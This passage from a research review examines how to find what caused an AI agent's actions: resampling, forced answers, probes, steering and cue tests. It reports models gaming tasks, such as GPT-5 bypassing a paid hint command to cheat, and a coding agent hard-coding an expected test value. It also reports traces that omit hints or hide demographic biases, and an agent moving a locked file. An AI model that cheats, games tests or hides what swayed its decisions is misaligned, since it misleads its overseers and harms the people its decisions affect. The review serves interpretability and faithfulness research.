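GPT-5 showed no comparable turning point. The labelled actions did not separate its cheating runs from the others, and the researchers resampled only three runs. One was the run described earlier, in which the chance of a hint rose gradually. In one of the two cheating runs, the highest-scoring action was GPT-5 bypassing the paid hint command and loading the hint engine directly. That action was itself the cheating, so its score does little to explain what led to it. When the researchers resampled that point 20 times, GPT-5 never repeated the action.

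A rare action can still be the correct explanation of a single run. If GPT-5 would load the hint engine in only one run in a hundred, that choice did turn this run towards cheating, but it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 usually starts cheating this way. Failing to reproduce an action in 20 attempts also doesn't prove that it is very rare, because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

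### How much 20 reruns can show

The uncertainty depends on how many of the 20 runs count. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between two neighbouring points when the true ratio is near one half.

| Runs that take a hint or cheat, at each point | Margin of error on an action's importance |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±31 percentage points |
| 10 | ±44 points |
| 5 | ±62 points |

In the other GPT-5 cheating run, at one point none of the 20 reruns took a hint or cheated, so the ratio was zero divided by zero. At the next point, one rerun took a hint and one cheated, so the ratio was 0.5, based on two reruns. The researchers warn that the measure is misleading there. Counting cheating, hints and ordinary play as separate outcomes would avoid the problem, because all 20 reruns would count at every point.

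Even with all 20 runs, the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in the o3 run has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The data can't show which of the actions in between produced it. Testing ten actions that have no effect would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

The o3 finding is stronger than any one of these comparisons, because the same fork stood out in four separate runs and the researchers had already suspected it from the labelled actions. Gerson and Aditya call the evidence moderate, which seems right. The GPT-5 result is much weaker evidence that no turning point exists, because three runs with this much noise could easily miss one.

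Doing all the reruns from a single point gives more precise results. The researchers did 200 reruns of GPT-5 from just after it had lost the practice game, and it cheated in 43 of them. They sorted the runs by whether the summary of the model's next thought expressed ethical concerns about cheating. All the runs shared the same history, so differences in earlier actions could not distort the comparison.

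GPT-5 cheated slightly more often when it had voiced such concerns. An agent that thinks about exploits is more likely both to worry about them and to use them, so the researchers compared only runs in which GPT-5 had considered exploits. The difference reversed and shrank to about 3 percentage points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The concerns may have had no effect, or one too small to detect with 200 runs.

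Changing the game's rules gave clearer answers than resampling individual actions. As the price of a hint rose, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro all bought fewer hints and cheated more. At a price of 11 points, where even a win would leave the agent at −1, they almost never bought one. Each price had only 20 runs, but a steady trend across several prices, three models and two games is hard to explain by chance. The trend shows that the price affected the decision, but not at which step it did so. The project cost about $3,000, nearly all of it for access to the closed models.

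### How far the last thought fixes the action

In the coding run, T3 nearly determines the edit. Many thoughts before a tool call are vaguer, such as a plan to look more closely at an image. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a thought leaves open. It used small Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which read images and text and could run Python code, search the web or zoom in on an image.

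The researchers took the thought before the first tool call in a failed run and had the model continue from that same thought 16 times. Another model grouped the 16 resulting calls by purpose. On average, they fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups, depending on the tool. For about 30% of the thoughts, all 16 calls fell into the same group.

The last thought often leaves the agent a real choice to make as it writes the tool call. If three kinds of call are equally likely, the log probability of the one it chose is at most about −1.1. No earlier step explains why the agent chose that kind over the others, because the choice was random. A method that divides all the responsibility among earlier steps will miss this randomness.

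The number of groups doesn't show how evenly the calls were spread. Three groups could mean that 14 calls agreed and the other two each differed, or that the calls split six, five and five. Two calls drawn at random would match 77% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. The thoughts also came from failed runs, where the model may have been less sure than usual what to do. Checking the model's confidence in a particular call takes little compute. Kang and colleagues found that the average probability of a call's tokens closely tracked a fuller measure of the model's uncertainty, with a correlation of 0.84.

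The study examined this variation to improve training. When every tool-using attempt at a question had failed, its method kept a thought from one attempt and drew four new continuations from it. In about 12% of these groups of four, at least one continuation succeeded, so the original thought had not made failure inevitable in those cases. This doesn't show that the original tool call caused all of those failures, because the new continuations also contained new results and new thoughts.

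A thought can also discuss an action that never happens. One of their examples shows a street in Hong Kong and the question "What is the number to the left of 1000?" The answer is 2563, from a telephone number on a sign. A model trained with a standard method repeatedly considered zooming in, never did, and settled on 999 because it comes before 1000. The model's other three attempts followed the same pattern. A reader who saw only the plan to zoom in would have predicted the wrong next step.

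### How much the tool's result contributes

An agent's answer can be wrongly attributed to a tool result. If an answer becomes more likely after an agent zooms in on an image, the zoomed-in image may have shown something useful, or the model may simply have become more confident after using a tool. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. They drew a causal graph in which a tool call can affect the answer through the image it returns or directly through the text of the call. They then tested six open models on five sets of questions about small details in large images.

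The simplest test compared answering with and without tools. The effect of tools ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 21.3, depending on the model and the questions. This comparison shows whether having tools helps, but not whether the returned images are responsible.

The researchers next replaced every image the tool returned with a randomly chosen part of the same picture. They let each model continue freely from the replacement images rather than replaying its original thoughts, because those thoughts already contained what the model had seen in the real images.

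The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions. The last column shows accuracy when models had to answer once they reached the limit of 12 tool calls.

| Model | No tools | Real images | Random images | Random images, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | |
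| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes used the tool about once per question, but replacing the tool's images with random ones made no difference. In one example, the researchers gave it random coloured dots when it tried to zoom in on a glove. In its next thought, DeepEyes described the glove as "indeed made of a flexible material" and gave the answer it had already favoured. Anyone reading that trace would think the image had confirmed the answer. Thyme's result is much weaker evidence, because Thyme used the tool on only about one question in ten and so received few false images.

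The other models' large drops also need careful interpretation. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often noticed that an image was wrong and kept asking for another until they ran out of calls. Forcing the Qwen models to answer recovered about two thirds of their losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss reflects missing visual evidence, along with other reactions to the false images. But Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no tools and only 73.0% with random images and a forced answer. Missing the real images cannot easily explain that gap, since the model didn't have them in either case, so the false images must have confused or misled it. Its drop therefore overstates how much the real images had contributed.

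For single tool calls, the researchers used a measure that doesn't let the model continue. They stop the run, make the model choose an answer, and calculate the gap *g* between the probability of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one. They do this after the real image and after a random part of the picture, with the preceding text unchanged. The difference is the visual evidence gain (VEG):

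VEG = *g*(real image) − *g*(random image)

Suppose the gap is 0.20 before the call, 0.85 after the real image and 0.35 after a random one. The call and its result raised the gap by 0.65. A random image would have raised it by 0.15, so the content of the real image accounts for the remaining 0.50. The averages on V* were as follows.

| Model | Rise with the real image | Rise with a random image | VEG |
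|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

For DeepEyes, a random image produced 87% of the rise. Component gains could therefore mislead too, because a method that credits a tool result with everything that changed when it arrived could rank DeepEyes's images as important even though their content hardly mattered. For Qwen3-VL-8B, almost all of the rise depended on what the image showed. The model made 64% of its calls when the gap already exceeded 0.95, and images had almost no effect in those cases. On its other calls, the average VEG was 0.55.

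Wang and colleagues then sorted whole runs into groups. In "calling without looking" runs, the model already strongly favoured the correct answer or no image helped it. In "looking without planning" runs, an image helped, but the model either kept calling the tool after it had enough evidence or used up its calls. They call the remaining tool-using runs "calibrated".

| Model | No tool call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Accuracy gain from tools, in points | Contribution of calibrated runs |
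|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

Most of the benefit came from the calibrated runs, which were a minority for every model. The thoughts are consistent with this, since the model had already written its final answer before the call in about 58% of runs classed as calling without looking, compared with 28% of calibrated runs.

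The grouping makes the pattern look somewhat cleaner than it is. A run can count as calibrated only if an image moved the model towards the correct answer, so that group was bound to contain the improvements. The rule also counts a run as calling without looking if its images moved the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B's incorrect runs, even the most helpful call lowered the gap by 0.43 on average. The model had looked at those images, and they had made its answer worse. To explain a model's answer, an investigator should measure the gap for that answer instead of the correct one.

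These results also come from a setting where the models had unusually little need for tool results. The models could see the whole picture from the start, and zooming in only added detail. They answered more than 80% of the V* questions correctly without any tool, whereas a coding agent can't guess an error message in the same way.

The same test would still be useful for the coding run. An investigator could change O1 to "expected 58, got 41" and let the agent continue. If the agent then hard-codes 58, it is using the content of the message. For O2, the investigator could return a file of the same length with clear code. If hard-coding remains just as likely, the unclear code did not cause the shortcut.

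## Finding the point at which the model has decided

A step written after the model has settled on an action cannot have caused that action, however relevant it looks. Suppose the coding agent decides to use a constant as soon as it sees the unclear code, then writes three sentences comparing a constant with a repair of the code. A reader would think those sentences led to the edit, but the agent had decided before writing them.

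Saying that a model has "decided" on an action can mean that it would choose that action if it had to act now, that it will probably choose it in the end, or that nothing it writes or reads later is likely to change its choice. Most methods for finding when the model decided measure what it would do now. An investigator can safely ignore the later steps only if nothing in them could change the choice.

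### Three ways to date a decision

Forced answering, the older test from the Thought Anchors experiments, interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. To find when the model decided, the investigator interrupts it at many points and looks for the one where the answer stops changing.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Here, it predicts the model's final answer from the activations from the reasoning so far, without interrupting the run. Researchers also use probes to predict which steps matter and to look for computation behind filler text.

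A text reader is another language model that sees only the written trace. It predicts the answer the trace will reach, or replies that it cannot tell yet. If a probe can identify the answer long before the text reader can, the model may have favoured that answer without writing it down.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of graduate-level science.

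An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, predicted R1's MMLU answers 32% of the time, close to chance. An attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on, reached 88%, averaged over all positions in the trace. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, so the probe was not computing the answers itself.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model already strongly favours its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working on the question. They measure this as the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improve over the trace.

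| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS. Some of the text reader's lag also comes from its instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early.

High probe confidence does not always mean that R1 has finished deciding. In one MMLU trace, on the meaning of "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% throughout. In another, on a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2, but at step 38 R1 corrected the version to Python 3 and changed its answer.

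The researchers also checked whether phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. The abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but these figures show only that they are about twice as common in traces where confidence fell below 90%. Within a trace, the researchers found no consistent order between these phrases and shifts in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" doesn't reliably show when the model changed its mind.

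Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On average, then, most of the later reasoning was unnecessary for getting the right answer, though it could still matter for a particular question.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, try to locate the decision at a single sentence. They cut the trace after every sentence *i*, force an answer and record *p*ᵢ, the highest probability the model gives to any answer. The commitment boundary *i*\* is the sentence with the largest rise:

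Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

*i*\* = the value of *i* for which Δᵢ is largest

If confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning and then 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.68.

Every trace has a largest rise, so the formula returns a boundary even if the model decided gradually. The evidence for a sudden change is the size of that rise relative to the second largest. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the median ratio between the two was 4.6. Scalena and colleagues conclude that in most traces one sentence takes the model from no clear answer to its final one.

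That sentence is not necessarily the one that mattered most, because the largest rise may come when the model finishes a calculation it planned much earlier. Forced answering gives little weight to a plan the model has not yet carried out, as the base-16 problem showed.

The researchers excluded three kinds of trace:

- those where the model answered correctly without any reasoning
- those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5
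- those where a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one, which would confuse the probabilities

These exclusions remove the cases where the model knew the answer from the start, which were common in the MMLU experiments. They also guarantee a substantial rise in every remaining trace. The results therefore describe problems on which reasoning clearly helped.

On four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, gemma-4-26B usually reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect, but they had kept the questions that the model could answer immediately.

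Scalena and colleagues tested whether the remaining reasoning matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and then forcing an answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged when the numbers came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when they came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct copy to use. When they altered the later numbers, they left all the earlier reasoning intact. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases. The researchers call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it, but the model was clearly still reading this text. They warn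 against concluding that it is useless, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer.

They also trained a probe to recognise when the model had reached its final answer. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens on a mathematics benchmark but lost about a tenth of the correct answers. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. The largest median saving for any combination of model and problem set was 55%.

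### What a readable answer proves

A probe may detect the word the model is about to write instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They looked at the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% expected from guessing), and the final-answer probe 22.1% (18.6% from guessing). The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer to 86% one token before.

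Multiple-choice questions gave the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, the probe could read its final answer more easily than the next option it would mention, often before the model had referred to any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. This supports the finding that models often favour an answer early on such questions. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so Han and colleagues can't say why the results differed.

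An early answer must also persist through the rest of the reasoning to count as a decision. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only when its forced answer is correct at the current cut and at every later one, which is a stricter criterion than the largest rise in confidence. In its arithmetic tasks, probes could read the carried digits throughout the reasoning, but the forced answer usually became stably correct only near the end.

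Editing activations can test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. According to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction associated with the answer's token changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. So the model did use that direction. But a model needs it to write the answer no matter when it decided, so this result doesn't show whether the decision came early or late.

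### Forcing an action

Forced answering has a further problem with agents, because an agent may not yet be able to carry out the action it would eventually choose. In the coding run, the agent can't write a repair before it has read the file, so if the investigator forces an edit before then, a constant may be the only edit available. In the table below, the middle column adds invented results for forced edits, and the last column repeats the invented percentages for the original agent.

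| Cut after | Hard-codes 42 if forced to edit at once | Hard-codes 42 if allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| O1: "expected 42, got 41" | 75% | 10% |
| T2: considers returning 42 and opens the file | 92% | 30% |
| O2: the file holds unclear code | 90% | 85% |
| T3: decides to return 42 | 99% | 99% |

Going by the forced edits, the agent had almost settled on a constant by T2. But 70% of reruns from that point end differently, usually because the agent finds code it can repair.

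*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a grid world, where this problem doesn't arise because the agent always has the same four moves to choose from. At each turn, gpt-oss-20b saw a map, reasoned and moved one square towards a key, a locked door or a goal. The researchers forced the model to choose a move at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 moves. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

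The model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after its preferred move had changed six times on average. For 753 moves, the researchers could also find where the text stated a choice. In nearly every case, the forced move had settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

An observer can identify this commitment point only in hindsight, because a preference that has been stable for a hundred tokens may still change. Its stability may also depend on what the model writes next. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the second most likely move was correct, then forced the model to move immediately. Even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, the sentence changed the forced move in 62.5% of cases. Across all cases, a neutral sentence changed it 9.6% of the time. The test probably exaggerates how easily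 the model's choice changes, because models often reject text inserted from outside and this one had no chance to.

Later steps can also keep the model from reversing a decision. After seeing the unclear code, the coding agent might write "the user only asked for the test to pass". If forced to edit the code at that point, it would write in a constant with or without this sentence, so forced answering would show no effect. But without the sentence, the agent might have started to worry about the wrong calculation and fixed it. Resampling from before and after the sentence would detect that effect.

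### The tool-call direction

An agent repeatedly chooses between calling a tool and replying directly. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal state that governs this choice. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

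Averaging the difference in activations between the two versions over 300 pairs, at the last token of the prompt and one layer of the network, gives a direction in the model's activations. On held-out pairs, adding this direction made the model start a tool call on every "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write"-type request.

The same direction had a weaker effect in long conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to customers and use tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random direction of the same size changed at most 1.5% of the choices. The researchers found similar directions in six other models.

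They also traced the source of the tendency to call a tool. With the full system prompt, a neutral coding request led to a tool call with a probability of 0.85. Removing the template that shows how to format a call reduced this almost to zero. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed the tendency, while verbs such as "write" mostly did not affect it. A tool call may therefore depend more on formatting instructions at the top of the prompt than on the agent's reasoning.

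The experiment can't show whether the choice came before the reasoning, because the researchers switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode. They changed the activations just before the model wrote its first token, so the direction could be a signal for the next token, like the one Han and colleagues found before a candidate's name. The direction also controls only whether the model calls a tool. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes similar directions for individual tools, which switched the model to a different tool in 56% to 78% of held-out pairs.

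*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason before acting. Before Qwen3-4B or GLM-Z1-9B had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether the model would call a tool, with a score above 0.90 on both benchmarks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The score dropped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. Early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. These results may partly reflect how easy the requests were to classify. For example, a request can come with no tools, and a probe that detected this would predict the outcome without detecting a decision.

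The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, this reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. The model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally explained that it couldn't. When pushed towards a tool call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

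This shows that a trace can rationalise a choice imposed from outside, but not that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering also affected all the later reasoning. Reasoning also made the model easier to steer. On one benchmark, steering produced an unwanted tool call in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned and 29% when it didn't, so the reasoning probably helped bring about the new choice.

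Other models seem to decide later. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering before the reasoning changed the answers of ordinary instruction-tuned models but had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model has to decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before the reasoning, a probe could identify about half the time which of five types of situation the model faced, but no probe could read the decision until late in the trace. Recognising the situation and choosing what to do were separate in that model, and a researcher probing early activations in other tasks could easily confuse the two.

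### When a tool result reopens the choice

These experiments mostly measure when a model decides on a single answer or move. In a long agent run, each tool result can give the agent a reason to change its plan, and whether it changes the plan may depend on whether it reasons again after seeing the result.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to move files without touching locked ones. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock had changed without saying whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to combine the message with what it already knew. In some cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later message meant that it was now locked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 such cases when it acted without new reasoning, and in 21 of 75 when it reasoned first.

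The researchers also tested changes in the other direction, from locked to unlocked. Overall, the net share of cases in which the new message correctly changed the action rose from 7% without new reasoning to 33% with it. So a tool result can change a decision the agent has already made, but the agent may still act on an outdated conclusion even after reasoning again.

The new reasoning also had a strong effect on the action. In a related test, Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file after its own reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text written for a history in which the file was unlocked, the model moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, so an early preference can't have fixed those actions.

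In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta (2026) looked for commitment by having Llama-3.1-70B research the same questions several times and comparing its activations at the same step of each run. The more similar the activations were at step 4, the less the runs varied overall, but the correlation was only −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. The activations may also have been similar only because the runs had found the same evidence. The measure shows when runs tend to stabilise, but not when the agent chose a particular final action.

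Replacing a tool result is a more informative test when the final action follows many tool calls. If the coding agent hard-codes 42 even when the file at O2 contains clear code, it had probably decided by T2. If it repairs the clear code instead, it had not yet decided.

Even then, the agent may not decide at a single point. At T2 it might already plan to repair the code if it is clear and hard-code a workaround if it is unclear. O2 would then determine the action without changing the plan. Forced answers and answer probes can't distinguish this from a choice made on reading the file, because both test for one answer at each point. Finding such a conditional plan requires rerunning the agent with several different tool results, and the number of combinations grows with every further call.

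## Detecting influences the trace never mentions

Suppose the user's request to the coding agent also says that the lead engineer usually just returns the expected value. The agent hard-codes the answer in 10 of 100 runs without this remark and in 40 of 100 runs with it (invented figures), yet no trace mentions the engineer. The remark is an unmentioned influence, meaning something in the input that changes the action but never appears in the trace. A method that scores only the agent's thoughts will miss it, and someone reading the trace has no reason to suspect it.

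### The cue test

To test for influences the trace never mentions, researchers add a cue to the input and see whether the action changes. If it does, they check whether the trace mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too, but gave other reasons for it in their traces. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

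Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints suggesting that they had already given a certain answer (35.5%) and hints presented as a person's opinion (53.9%), although Young had expected the lowest rates for hints placed in metadata or grading code.

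A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap is weak evidence of suppression, because a final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway, but people who see only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints that gave a person's opinion, some classifiers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The study's 41,832 runs also amount to only one run per question without a hint and one with each hint. If a model's answer varies between two options from run to run, any change to the prompt can shift it to the hinted one, and there is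 then no influence for the trace to mention.

### Searching for influences nobody has guessed

A cue test only covers cues that somebody thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the search:

1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might affect the decision.
2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of every input, one with the feature and one without it.
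3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The method drops any feature that the traces cite as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.
5. A statistical test checks whether decisions flipped more often in one direction than in the other.

The researchers applied this method to seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found influences that earlier studies had identified by hand, such as gender and race, and new ones, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points and mostly favoured women and candidates with names common among Black Americans. About a third of the detected effects, across all decisions, have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so those results are less certain.

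In one case, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. For example, the model called an applicant's debts too high in one version and acceptable in the other, although the finances were identical. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

The reported effect and significance level imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority-religion version and 130 against it. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, about 260 of these flips were due to chance and only about 90 to the sentence about religion. In the chance cases, the model had no influence to mention. At the extreme, if every mention of religion came from the other 90 cases, the model cited it in nearly half of them. The search therefore shows that religion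 affects the approval rate, but it can't show that religion decided a particular application. The low rate of mentions also makes the model seem to have left out a real influence more often than it did.

### How an unmentioned cue acts

A cue could fix the answer before the model begins to reason, or it could bias the reasoning a little at each step. To find out which, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with hints, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", that always pointed to a wrong option. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each one they picked a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

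They then cut each trace after every sentence and transplanted each partial trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint. The model continued each one 100 times. The hint could influence these continuations only through the transplanted text.

The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted text grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back over a step, so the model's reasoning is genuine but slanted. They also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often across all traces when the prompt contained a hint, which suggests the model questioned itself less.

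Some rise was inevitable, because every chosen trace ended in the hinted answer, and a model that continues from a nearly finished argument will usually reach the same conclusion. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar curve, but the researchers did not test this. Gradual rises also occur without hints. In Du and colleagues' mathematics problems, a small reasoning model reached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed how the model reasoned, because it was measured across all the traces, not just those that ended in the hinted answer.

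Du and colleagues' experiment on personal disputes seems to show the opposite: few steps had any measurable effect when the prompt included an expert's opinion. The model agreed with the opinion on 95% of the disputes when the prompt included it and on 37% when it didn't, so the opinion mostly settled the answer at the start. Their reruns kept the opinion in the prompt, where it could affect the answer directly at every point, while the transplants measured only the influence that had passed into the reasoning text. The opinion was also much stronger than many of the professor hints. A cue can therefore affect the answer directly or through the reasoning text, and scoring the steps one by one would not reveal either effect.

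### A bias spread over ordinary sentences

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They took eight résumés on which its decisions varied and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model wrote 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name.

Running 100 rollouts from every sentence of so many traces would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers ran one from each sentence and grouped similar sentences from different traces into 32 clusters per résumé. A cluster's effect is the average advantage of its sentences, where the outcome is a "yes".

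One of the most helpful sentences was "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." It raised the chance of an interview by 1 to 8 percentage points, apparently because it made clear that the decision was not yet about hiring. On most of the résumés, the model wrote this sentence more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. The sentence does not refer to race or gender, so a monitor that searches the trace for signs of bias would find nothing wrong.

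Across all the clusters, sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for Black women, with a correlation of 0.25. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the choice of sentences could account for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

The second figure is weaker evidence about causes because the regression uses only correlations. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a refusal 99% of the time, but the researchers note that it has almost no effect of its own because the earlier text has already determined the decision. If some clusters contain such conclusions, they will seem to introduce a bias that entered the trace earlier. The cluster effects avoid this problem because they measure the change at each sentence, but a correlation of 0.25 leaves most of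 the variation between clusters unexplained.

### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues conclude from cue tests and similar evidence that a trace is not, by itself, an explanation. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They call a trace faithful only if it meets three conditions:

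- The reasoning is sound by the standards of its subject.
- The stated reasons are causally relevant, so that reversing one would change the conclusion.
- The trace discloses all the relevant causes.

A trace that omits a decisive hint fails the last condition. A trace can also fail the first condition. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction. The causal relevance condition is harder to apply, because when researchers reverse a sentence to test its effect, the model may reject the reversed sentence or find the original idea elsewhere in the trace.

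In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply from December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have mistaken incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many components, and a short text has to leave most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, their judge model found no mention of the hint in the trace. They then used other tests on the traces that seemed to omit the hint.

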